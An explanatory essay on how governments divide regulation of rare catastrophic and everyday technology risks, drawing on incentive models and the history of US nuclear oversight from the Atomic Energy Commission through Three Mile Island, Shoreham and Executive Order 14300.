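# Who Governs Catastrophic and Everyday Technology Risks: Nuclear Safety, Biosecurity, Pandemics and AI

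## Rare catastrophes, everyday harms and the bodies that govern them

Governments control the dangers of technology through many organisations. A medicines agency licenses drugs, an aviation authority certifies aircraft, and a data protection office fines companies that misuse personal records. For a smaller set of dangers, such as a reactor meltdown, a deliberately released pathogen or a pandemic, governments also call on intelligence services, armed forces and disaster agencies. One technology often carries both everyday and catastrophic risks. A nuclear plant can expose a worker to slightly too much radiation during routine maintenance, or contaminate a province. Artificial intelligence (AI) also carries both, since its uses range from screening job applicants to, potentially, helping someone build a weapon. Scholars of public administration have long disagreed about how to divide this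 work and whether one body can do all of it well.

### Two kinds of risk

An everyday risk causes limited harm each time, but occurs often enough for officials to count, investigate and correct the harm. Examples are car crashes, faulty pacemakers and wrongful refusals of credit. A catastrophic risk is unlikely to occur, but would do so much harm that society cannot rely on learning from repeated cases or on compensating victims afterwards.

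Catastrophes differ from everyday harms in how the deaths occur rather than in how many there are. In *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012) note that smoking kills about 400,000 Americans a year, but they would not classify it as a catastrophe because the total is the sum of many isolated individual risks. A natural disaster with the same toll would be monumental. Psychologists draw a similar line between a "dread risk", which kills many people at once, and a "continuous risk", which kills them over a longer period. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* gives the example of one event that threatens 100 people at once and another that threatens ten people a year for ten years.

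Definitions of catastrophic risk differ on how large the harm must be. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, reserves "catastrophic" for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people, but notes that other legal scholars apply it to terrorism and nuclear accidents. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, report a threshold of 10% to 25% of the world's population for *global* catastrophic risk, and add that no definition is generally accepted. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 gives no figure and refers instead to the failure of critical infrastructure or "significant harm to human civilization".

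No reactor accident would meet the higher thresholds. But in deciding who should govern a risk, the number of deaths matters less than the two features in the definition above: officials see too few cases to learn from, and money cannot repair the harm. Viscusi and Zeckhauser observe that insurance can replace lost earnings or a lost house but cannot compensate someone who has died, so the effort has to go into preventing such harms. A meltdown that kills few people but empties a region for decades has both features to a large degree.

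### Three kinds of body and six tasks

A sector regulator is a civilian body that sets and enforces rules for one industry or one kind of harm. It normally publishes its rules, consults the firms that must obey them and defends its decisions in court. A security body is an intelligence, defence or police organisation concerned mainly with deliberate attack, and much of its information is secret. An emergency body plans for disasters and directs the response to them, whatever the cause.

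Responsibility for a risk covers at least six tasks, each with its own requirements.

| Task | What it requires | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Legal authority, technical standards, consultation | Sector regulator |
| Inspecting | Access to sites and records; staff who know the equipment | Sector regulator |
| Gathering intelligence | Secret sources and the means to protect them | Security body |
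| Planning for emergencies | Stockpiles, exercises, agreements with local services | Emergency body or a ministry |
| Responding | Command of people and equipment within hours | Emergency body, joined by a security body if officials suspect an attack |
| Investigating afterwards | Power to compel evidence; independence from anyone who may be at fault | Regulator, police or a separate investigation board |

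A government can divide these tasks among agencies in many ways. In American civil aviation, for instance, the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules and inspects the airlines, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and is free to criticize the regulator. Each division makes the agencies depend on one another for information. An inspector's notes should shape the emergency plan, an investigation's findings should change the rules, and intelligence about a plot does no good if nobody with access to it may speak to the plant's owner. The law-review note *Litigating Catastrophe* cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber, who describes disaster law as a "circle of risk management" made up of mitigation, emergency response, compensation and rebuilding. That circle fails if the agencies responsible for its parts don't share what they know.

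### Why a competent regulator may neglect the rare event

Suppose a technology kills 100 people a year in ordinary accidents and also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million. The rare event accounts for 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year, ten times the ordinary toll. The chance that it doesn't happen in a given decade is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%, so in almost every decade the regulator will record roughly 1,000 deaths, all from ordinary accidents. If the regulator budgets in proportion to those recorded deaths, it will spend nothing on preventing the rare event, which accounts for ten-elevenths of expected deaths.

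Officials learn little from a decade without a catastrophe. Suppose an official gives even odds to two estimates of its yearly chance, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. After ten years without one, the official's confidence in the higher estimate should fall only from 50% to 49.8%. By contrast, if a new rule halves deaths from ordinary accidents, from about 100 a year to about 50, the drop is far larger than chance would explain, and anyone can see it within a year or two. A measure that cuts the probability of the catastrophe by a tenth saves twice as many expected lives (100 a year against 50), but its effect does not show up in any record.

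The obvious objection is that nobody knows whether the probability is 1 in 1,000. Viscusi and Zeckhauser concede that these probabilities are very hard to assess, and the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, say it is misleading to put numbers on pandemics or nuclear annihilation. Phillips-Robins answers that officials cannot avoid deciding, and that doing nothing amounts to treating the probability as negligible. That seems right, but it does not tell officials which frightening scenarios to spend money on, and the number of possible scenarios grows as they consider lower probabilities.

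The way regulators set their agendas makes the neglect worse. In the United States, according to Phillips-Robins, about a third of agency regulations carry out explicit demands from Congress, and most of the others are routine updates of earlier rules. A danger that has never led to a statute or a rule therefore has no easy way onto the agenda. Elected politicians also have reasons to wait. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) argues that a low-frequency threat is certain to materialise eventually if nobody acts, yet each successive government may leave it alone. In the example above, the disaster has about a 0.4% chance of happening during a government's four-year term. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) adds that politicians may delay without justification when the costs of a precaution are immediate and the benefits are in the distant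 future.

The law professor Jonathan Wiener calls this pattern of neglect the "tragedy of the uncommons". The name plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which many users each take a little more from a shared pasture or fishery until they ruin it. Such losses build up gradually, and societies can learn from them and organise. Wiener used the phrase in a 2005 review of Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* to describe dangers that may give no sign of getting worse before they strike. Wiener (2016) developed the idea at length and named three mechanisms behind the neglect.

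The first is unavailability. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they recall an example, and nobody recalls an event that has not happened. The second is mass numbing. Concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a million deaths may move people hardly more than a handful. The third is underdeterrence. Lawsuits, fines and lost elections restrain people only if the courts, the voters and the culprit's money all survive the harm. A firm with assets of $10 billion can lose no more than that, whether it causes $10 billion of damage or $10 trillion. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of Wiener's public lecture, reports his conclusion from this that the best case for precaution is society's inability to learn from experience, and that mere uncertainty is a weaker one.

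*When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* starts from the contrary finding that people react more strongly to rare mass-casualty events than to continuous risks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and fatal highway crashes rose. Wiener's 2005 review acknowledges similar research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others.

Timing probably explains much of the conflict. *High impact low probability events*, a review of the research, describes how people prepare too little before a disaster and overreact after it, when vivid images inflate their estimates of the chance of a repeat. Laboratory work is consistent with the under-preparation. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, participants facing losses took a gamble 79% of the time even though it occasionally produced the worst available result, as though they were ignoring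 that result. If attention to risk shifts in this way, a government that designs its institutions in the year after a disaster will balance rare catastrophes against everyday harms very differently from one that does so in the year before.

*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports interviews with 16 people involved in governing AI and biotechnology, including civil servants in Britain, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Many were sceptical of existing arrangements, and several thought that governments would improve them only after a disaster. A UN policy lead on health security said in early 2020, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". The sample was small and grew through personal contacts, so the interviews cannot establish how common these views were among policymakers.

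### How effort moves to the measured task

The way an organisation rewards its staff can lead them to neglect rare events, even when nobody misjudges the odds. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides attention among several tasks when the employer can measure the results of only some of them. In its running example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores works harder on what the test covers and neglects to encourage curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which it does not cover.

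A numerical example shows the mechanism. Suppose a safety inspector willingly works 40 hours a week on a fixed salary. The inspector will work a 41st hour only for an extra $1, a 42nd only for another $2, and so on. Spending h hours a week on ordinary accidents saves 10 × √h lives a year, while spending h hours a week on catastrophe prevention saves 30 × √h expected lives a year.

On a fixed salary, the inspector does not mind how the 40 hours are split and follows the employer's instructions. The best split is 4 hours on ordinary accidents and 36 on catastrophe, which saves 10 × 2 = 20 lives plus 30 × 6 = 180 expected lives, or 200 in all. Now the employer offers a bonus of $9 for each hour spent on ordinary accidents, the only work whose results anyone can count. The inspector works 49 hours and spends them all on ordinary accidents, because an hour on catastrophe is just as tiring and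 earns no bonus. This saves 10 × 7 = 70 lives.

| | Hours on ordinary accidents | Hours on catastrophe | Lives saved on the record | Expected lives saved in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 4 | 36 | 20 | 200 |
| $9 bonus | 49 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

The inspector is working longer and the published figures have improved more than threefold, but total protection has fallen by almost two-thirds. The size of the bonus hardly matters, since even one dollar would lead the inspector to stop working on catastrophic risks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general point for a case in which the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task. The best contract in that case pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker is indifferent to risk.

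Few public inspectors earn piece rates, but budgets, promotions and committee hearings may depend on the accident count in much the same way. Where they do, the same drift should appear. American forestry has a similar history. *Litigating Catastrophe* reports that for much of the twentieth century the US Forest Service tried to put out every wildfire by ten o'clock the next morning. The number of fires fell sharply, but dead wood piled up in the forests and fed later fires that were probably larger and more destructive. Legal liability also favors putting fires out, because courts generally shield the service from negligence claims when it fights an active fire, while some have let claims proceed over fires it lit deliberately to clear fuel.

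An employer in the model has two main remedies: weaken the reward for the measured task, so that it stops drawing effort away, or split the job. With some added assumptions, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that each task should have a single owner, and that one worker should get the easily measured tasks and another the hard-to-measure ones. Applied to governments, this favours one body for everyday harm and another for catastrophe. But the finding depends on a condition, stated in a footnote, that the assignment of jobs does not change what the employer knows. That condition usually fails when the jobs are divided between government agencies.

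### Whether to separate

The first argument for separate bodies is focus, and the multitask model is the most exact version of it. If a body is not responsible for everyday accidents, it cannot neglect catastrophes to improve its accident statistics. Another argument is secrecy. A regulator that must publish its reasons and consult industry cannot easily act on a classified report, and a company may prefer to disclose a dangerous weakness to officials who will keep it quiet. However, secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the work is any good.

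Separation can also free safety officials from promoters' influence. Some agencies have a dual mandate to promote an activity and regulate its safety, and critics suspect that they favor promotion whenever the two conflict. Viscusi and Zeckhauser see some virtue in a unified approach to catastrophes but oppose putting one administrator in charge of everything, because most agencies that deal with catastrophes have other roles "that should be kept separate".

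Christopher Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, gives a reason to be careful about blaming regulatory failures on dual mandates. He studied the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that both collected royalties from offshore oil and regulated drilling safety. The government broke the agency up after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, because many believed that its interest in revenue had corrupted its attention to safety. Carrigan found that view hard to sustain. The agency had already separated royalty collection from offshore oversight internally, and its leniency towards drillers matched what Congress and successive administrations wanted. A new safety agency that answered to the same politicians might well have been just as lenient. One case cannot show that dual mandates are harmless in general, but reformers who blame one still have to show that the conflict changed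 actual decisions.

The first argument against separation is that it can create a responsibility gap, a risk that no body is responsible for, because it is not always clear which body should respond to an event. A cluster of unexplained illness could be a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident or an attack, and each agency may assume that another is handling it. Agencies with neighbouring duties also compete for money and standing, which gives them a motive to withhold information.

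Lost expertise may be the most serious drawback of having a separate body for rare catastrophes. The people who know how a reactor valve or a laboratory freezer fails are those who deal with small failures every week, and some catastrophes begin as small failures. A body that handles only rare events has few cases to learn from and must rely on the regulator's knowledge. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model leaves out this information.

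A government might let two bodies oversee the same risks. The political scientist Martin Landau defended such overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), against reformers who regarded all duplication as waste. He drew his argument from engineering. If one body misses 10% of warning signs, adding a second that works independently and has the same error rate doubles the staff but cuts the share that both miss to 1%.

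The calculation depends on the safeguards failing independently. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan (2004) described three ways in which adding guards at nuclear sites can fail to make the sites safer. The extra guards may share a weakness, as when one of them turns out to be a traitor. Guards may slacken because they trust each other to catch what they miss. And managers who feel well protected may take greater risks.

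Landau's figures show how quickly the gain from a second body can disappear. If each body relaxes and misses 30% of warnings, both miss 9%, which is barely better than a single careful body. At 35%, both miss more than 12%, which is worse than the single body. If both depend on the same company's reports, and those reports omit the warning 5% of the time, adding more bodies to read them cannot bring the failure rate below 5%.

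Landau's advice also conflicts with Holmstrom and Milgrom's rule that each task should have one owner. Overlap helps most when the main danger is honest error and the bodies have different sources of information, but a single owner is better when the main danger is that each body will leave the work to the other.

### Five arrangements

Governments have settled on five broad ways of dividing the work, and each is open to some of the failures above.

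- One regulator handles both kinds of risk. The expertise stays together, and the rare event has to compete with the accident count for staff and attention.
- Separate regulators each take one kind. Each has a clear focus, and everything then depends on the boundary between them and on what they tell each other.
- A lead department, meaning one ministry, prepares for and manages a named emergency on behalf of the whole government, as a health ministry may do for a pandemic. Everyone knows whom to call, but the ministry may lack authority over the others whose help it needs.
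- A security body takes charge. It brings intelligence and secrecy, with the danger of mission displacement: the organisation's older tasks lose effort when a new one dominates its budget and leadership, a worry that arose over the US Coast Guard's rescue and safety work after 2001.
- A coordinating body, usually an office near the head of government, aligns the other agencies without running their programmes. It can spot a responsibility gap, and it often has neither the money nor the legal power to fill one.

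In practice, governments mix these arrangements. A coordinating body needs agencies to coordinate, and a lead department often depends on inspectors who report to another body.

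## Nuclear power in the United States: safety regulator, energy department and emergency agency

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme from the army. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear energy to private companies and made the AEC responsible for building weapons, encouraging a civilian power industry and protecting the public from the hazards of both. The same five commissioners funded reactor research, pressed utilities to order plants and decided whether those plants were safe enough to run.

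### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1961 the AEC tried to contain this conflict by separating its regulatory staff from the manager who ran its development programmes, but both groups still reported to the same commissioners. Critics soon attacked the AEC's handling of both everyday and catastrophic risks. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the AEC's Livermore laboratory, argued that thousands more people would die of cancer each year if the whole population received the routine radiation dose the AEC permitted. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC was not complying with the new environmental law. The following year the AEC held hearings on the emergency pumps that flood a reactor after it loses its cooling water. Engineers from the AEC's laboratories testified that they doubted the agency's assurances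 about the pumps.

Supporters of nuclear power also wanted to split the AEC. After the oil embargo of 1973, they wanted an agency that could develop every kind of energy, and many expected a separate regulator to work faster and earn more trust. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, took over licensing, rule-making and inspection for commercial reactors and radioactive materials. Research, promotion and weapons production went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which Congress folded into the new Department of Energy in 1977.

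To protect the NRC from political pressure, Congress gave it five members with staggered five-year terms, allowed no more than three from one party, and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The NRC regulates commercial reactors, while the Energy and Defense Departments can regulate non-commercial ones, such as defence facilities and demonstration projects (Nuclear News, *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD*, 2026). Despite the split, the Energy Department therefore continued to both run and regulate its own reactors and weapons plants. In 1988, after years of contamination at those plants, Congress added an outside safety board that can make recommendations to the department but not give it orders. Some members of Congress have since proposed that the department oversee AI because of its laboratories and its experience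 with secret work.

### Three Mile Island

The new arrangement faced its first major test at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Misreading their instruments, they cut back the emergency cooling water while the reactor was losing coolant through the valve. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and the highest dose to anyone outside the plant was probably under 0.1 rem, less than most Americans receive from natural sources in a year.

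President Carter appointed the twelve-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 it reported that the main problem was with people and organisations rather than equipment. The NRC had inherited much of the AEC's staff and outlook, and the commission found that the AEC's old attitude of promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC's decisions. It also concluded that, after years without an injury to the public, the belief that plants were safe enough had become a conviction.

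It found that NRC staff had put great effort into one dramatic accident, the sudden rupture of a large pipe, in which automatic systems must act within seconds. They had paid much less attention to small leaks that develop over hours, where the outcome depends on the operators. This does not fit the usual account of regulators who neglect rare events. The accident began with a small failure that had happened before. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling water, but the reactor was at low power and no serious harm resulted. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo about the danger, but nobody passed the warning on to operators at other plants.

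Kemeny's commission wanted a single administrator to replace the five commissioners. Carter kept the five and strengthened the chairman's powers instead.

### Why planning beyond the fence went to FEMA

The accident also exposed how little anyone had planned for the people living nearby. Before 1979 the NRC required evacuation planning only for a small zone, which at Three Mile Island reached about two miles. Two days into the accident, NRC officials in Maryland misunderstood a radiation reading from above the plant and urged Pennsylvania to evacuate people. The NRC's chairman then advised the governor against a general evacuation. The governor suggested that pregnant women and preschool children within five miles leave, but about 144,000 people left the area. Within days, county officials drew up evacuation plans for ten miles around the plant, and then for twenty.

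According to the Kemeny Commission, the AEC and then the NRC had given off-site planning a low priority because they trusted the engineered safeguards and did not want to alarm the public. The NRC also had no authority over a county sheriff and no experience of moving people. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a better claim to that work, although it barely existed. It came into being on 1 April 1979, in the middle of the crisis. In *Emergency Preparedness Around Nuclear Facilities* (1979), testimony from seven weeks after the accident, Congress's auditors described three separate federal agencies that had shared civil emergency planning since 1973 and that FEMA was about to absorb. (FEMA itself became part of the Department of Homeland Security in 2003.)

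Kemeny's commission recommended that no new plant receive an operating licence until FEMA had approved the state's emergency plan. Carter gave FEMA the lead on off-site planning in December 1979, but the agreement that FEMA and the NRC signed the next month did not give it a veto. FEMA judges whether state and local plans are adequate and workable, while the NRC judges the operator's plan, considers FEMA's findings and makes the licensing decision. In a licensing dispute, the NRC presumes that FEMA's findings are correct unless someone shows otherwise.

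To license a plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. It judges this against 16 planning standards, covering matters such as warning the public and practising the plan. Since 1980 its rules for large plants have called for detailed planning within about ten miles, where people might breathe in a radioactive plume, and for controls on food and water out to about 50 miles.

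### A reactor emergency, step by step

Suppose instruments at a large plant show a serious leak at 2 p.m. The operator has 15 minutes to decide which of four emergency classes applies, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency", in which the core may be melting and a large release is possible. If it declares a general emergency at 2.15, it must warn the state and county by 2.30 and recommend how to protect the public. It must then call the NRC at once, no later than 3.15.

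The NRC opens its operations centre in Maryland and sends a team to the site. Its engineers read plant data over a direct link, make their own estimate of what is happening and advise the state. They can order the operator to act, but the operator's staff still run the reactor.

Depending on the state, the governor or local officials decide whether people should shelter indoors or leave, and federal agencies only advise them. Federal guidance suggests acting if people would otherwise receive between 1 and 5 rem over four days. Local officials sound the sirens, direct traffic and open reception centres.

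FEMA coordinates federal help to the state, such as shelter and supplies, and a presidential disaster declaration releases more money. The Energy Department predicts the path of the plume at its Livermore laboratory, measures radiation on the ground from aircraft, and sends field teams to join state and federal monitors at a shared centre. The Environmental Protection Agency takes over that monitoring when the work turns to clean-up. If someone caused the accident deliberately, the FBI leads the criminal investigation.

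| Task | Holder for a commercial reactor |
|---|---|
| Setting rules | NRC |
| Inspecting | NRC at the plant; FEMA evaluates off-site exercises |
| Gathering intelligence | FBI and intelligence agencies; the NRC turns their reports into security requirements |
| Planning for emergencies | Operator inside the fence; states and counties outside it, with FEMA review |
| Responding | Operator, state and county, with NRC, FEMA and Energy Department support |
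| Investigating afterwards | NRC; a presidential commission as well after Three Mile Island |

This division leaves each decision to someone who knows the subject, with the utility running the plant and the governor ordering any evacuation. But everyone outside the plant relies at first on the operator's account. At Three Mile Island, the operators did not know for hours that the core was uncovered, and extra agencies could not have corrected the error because they were all getting their information from the same control room. The NRC's direct data link reduces that dependence, though its readings still come from the plant's own instruments.

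### Where the operator's duty to defend the plant ends

The company and the state divide responsibility for plant security. The NRC writes a "design basis threat", which describes the numbers, weapons and training of the attackers that a plant's own guards must be able to defeat, and the help those attackers might have from inside. The details are secret. The NRC tests the guards with mock attacks.

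*Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), the AEC rule known as 10 CFR 50.13, excuses licence applicants from protecting a plant against attack "by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The AEC adopted it after an opponent of the Turkey Point plant in Florida raised the danger of an attack from Cuba. The exemption is easy to accept for missiles, since a utility cannot provide military air defence.

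The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not require plants to defend against attacks by enemies of the United States. That rule is harder to apply to terrorists, who may be enemies without being a foreign army. The Congressional Research Service, in *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014), described the strictness of plant security as a significant issue in Congress, especially since the attacks of September 11, 2001. After those attacks, the NRC strengthened the design basis threat, which defines the attacks plants must be able to defend against. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that NRC staff had shown drafts to the industry and that the final version left out some weapons to which the industry had objected. This created at least the appearance that the NRC had based the threat on what companies were willing to pay for.

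The GAO asked the NRC's commissioners to write down how they decide that an attack comes from an enemy of the United States, or is otherwise more than a private guard force can reasonably defeat. In 2007 the NRC revised its rule to include cyber attacks and attacks by water, but it left out attacks by aircraft because it considered stopping them the federal government's job. There is close to a responsibility gap for attacks that exceed the design basis threat but fall short of war, because the public has to rely on the police, the FBI and the armed forces, none of which is responsible for a particular plant the way its operator is.

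In June 2026 the NRC proposed giving plant operators more freedom in how they meet the design basis threat. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would keep that threat as the standard but drop the minimum of ten armed responders, cut required tactical drills from four a year to two, and have each guard join a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. Plants could rely on the police for part of their armed response, or for all of it with the Commission's prior approval. The NRC estimates savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the announcement that the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past.

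Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stricter reactor security, called this a return to complacency. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he objected that guards would no longer have to prevent an attack that released more radiation than Three Mile Island. He is right about the size of the release, because plants that chose the new standard would design their defences around a reference dose of 25 rem at the site boundary, at least 250 times the highest likely dose from the 1979 accident. However, the group's statement does not mention that a plant would need Commission approval before relying on the police alone. The group does welcome a provision to strengthen protection against theft of the more highly enriched fuel that many new reactor designs use.

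### Shoreham

The emergency planner has a different kind of power, and the best-known example is the case of the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York. The Long Island Lighting Company began building the plant in the early 1970s and spent more than $5 billion on it. It stood on the island's north shore, and many people living to the east would have had to drive past it to escape an accident.

After Three Mile Island, the company needed an off-site emergency plan. In February 1983 the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that no plan could protect the county's residents, and refused to adopt one. Surveys for the county suggested that, as in Pennsylvania, many more people would flee than were told to leave, and that they would block the roads. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county. The company then wrote a plan in which its own employees would direct traffic, but a New York court ruled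 in 1985 that a private company could not exercise police powers.

FEMA could evaluate the utility's emergency plan but could not make the county take part. Its regional director, Frank Petrone, resigned in April 1986 in a dispute with his superiors over a statement that the exercise could not give reasonable assurance of public safety without local government. The Chernobyl disaster that month made a compromise less likely. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules to let it assume that local officials would do their best in a real emergency and would probably follow the utility's plan. In 1988 President Reagan ordered FEMA to help with emergency planning where local governments declined to do it.

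With these changes, the NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989, but the plant never entered commercial service. The company had already agreed to sell it to the state for one dollar, in a settlement that let the company recover much of the plant's cost from customers.

The county had no legal veto, and the NRC eventually found a way around its refusal. The refusal still worked because it caused delay while the company was paying interest on billions of dollars. Massachusetts also refused to plan for its towns inside the ten-mile zone around the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. Seabrook's lead owner went bankrupt in 1988, but the NRC licensed the plant in 1990 and it went into service. An emergency planner can therefore stop a plant if its owner runs out of money or political support before the federal government overrides the refusal.

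New reactor designs could remove some of that leverage. In *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023), the NRC adopted a method for sizing the emergency planning zone according to the reactor's hazard. If the zone ends at the plant's fence, the county outside has no radiological plan to withhold and FEMA has no off-site plan to judge. This is reasonable if the hazard estimate is right, but the county loses its main way of disputing that estimate.

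### Executive Order 14300

The 1974 settlement came under pressure again on 23 May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). He accused the NRC of trying "to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without regard for the costs, and ordered that its mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and told it to revise its rules wholesale. It also required staff cuts, though some functions, such as licensing new reactors, could grow. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), described the aim as balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy for the economy and national security.

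Trump's Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish its rulemaking, but the agency did not plan to meet that date for the largest rules. As of 1 September, the final rules on security, microreactors, radiation protection and reactor licensing were due between 12 January and 26 February 2027, according to *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance compiled from the NRC's own schedule. The licensing proposal alone is 553 pages long (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

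The NRC published its final rule on contested hearings on 3 November. *Navigating Nuclear* (National Law Review, 2026) called the rule, which sets strict completion dates for hearings, the most significant change to the NRC's procedures since 2004. Two weeks later the NRC issued a rule narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts with a statutory role since 1957. *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reported that the committee would lose its regular review of the NRC's safety research and its power to recommend new rules and receive a reply within 90 days. The NRC also said that the committee's reviews do not cover off-site emergency preparedness or physical security. The committee rule takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive first.

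On the day Trump signed the orders, the White House said that they would not remove any NRC commissioners, NBC Los Angeles reported in *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman, who said that the president had given no cause. Annie Caputo, a Republican, resigned that summer. Nieh, who had worked for the NRC and a nuclear utility, later became chairman. Hanson's removal probably weakened the NRC's independence more than any single new rule, because it gave the remaining commissioners reason to doubt that their fixed terms protected them.

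### Reactors that the Energy Department authorises

Trump signed a companion order the same day, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), to speed up reactor testing under the Energy Department. An official told reporters that the Energy and Defense Departments would use their own legal authority to approve reactors on federal land for national security purposes, and that the NRC would have no direct role. The official said the reactors could power sites such as defence facilities and AI data centres. By autumn 2026 the army was assessing a site at Fort Benning, Georgia, for three one-megawatt reactors from the company Radiant, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

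A company that later wants to sell such a design commercially still needs an NRC licence. Under Executive Order 14300, if one of the departments has tested the design and found it safe, the NRC's review must "focus solely on risks that may arise from new applications". Jeremy Bowen, who heads the NRC's advanced reactor office, said of this approach in *NRC Unveils Plans to Streamline Reactor Reviews with DOE/DOW Data* (2026), "we're going to build on that work, not repeat it."

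In autumn 2026, the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactor licenses reuse data from the Energy and Defense departments. FedScoop's article *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* summarises nearly 140 comments on the proposal. Supporters called the usual route slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Oregon Department of Energy, warned that classified data could keep outsiders from checking the review and that the departments use different risk thresholds. The NRC responded by adding a passage confirming that safety standards stay the same, and said the rule does not let it skip an independent review.

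### The dispute over small risks

Defenders of Trump's order can point to a real bias towards caution, because the public blames a regulator for an accident but gives it no credit for a plant that opens on time. The harm from the coal or gas that a utility burns instead also falls outside the regulator's remit. An agency whose defining experience was Three Mile Island may well have overreacted, as people often do after a disaster. The order cites as evidence that the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two authorised after 1978 have entered commercial operation.

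Those figures are weaker evidence than they look. Orders for new plants were falling before the accident, as electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and utilities finished only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC's reviews added time and expense, but the agency did not stop the other twelve.

The order also combines two separate complaints. The first concerns everyday exposure to small doses of radiation. The NRC uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. At a risk of about 5% per sievert (100 rem), a dose of one millisievert to each of a million people would cause about 50 fatal cancers. If there is a safe threshold above one millisievert, the same dose would cause none. The second complaint concerns unlikely accidents, whose probability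 is hard to estimate because so few have happened. Someone could believe that the NRC devotes too much effort to small doses and too little to meltdowns.

The NRC's radiation model assumes that even small doses carry some risk. Trump had called the model unscientific and told the NRC to consider fixed limits. In July 2026 the agency proposed to keep the model because it had concluded that the evidence did not support a level below which radiation is categorically safe. The proposal would still drop the principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" and raise some public dose thresholds, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026).

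Critics reply that the government is recombining the promotion and regulation of nuclear power, which Congress separated in 1974. The comparison with the AEC is only partly fair, because the NRC does not build reactors or pay for them, and Congress itself told it in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 not to limit the use of nuclear energy unnecessarily. Carrigan's study of offshore drilling also suggests looking for decisions that the conflict actually changed, and here the evidence is mixed. The NRC kept its radiation model and withdrew parts of its hearings proposal. But in February 2026 it abandoned three planned rules on the security of spent fuel and a waste repository, citing the change in priorities under the order as one reason, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026).

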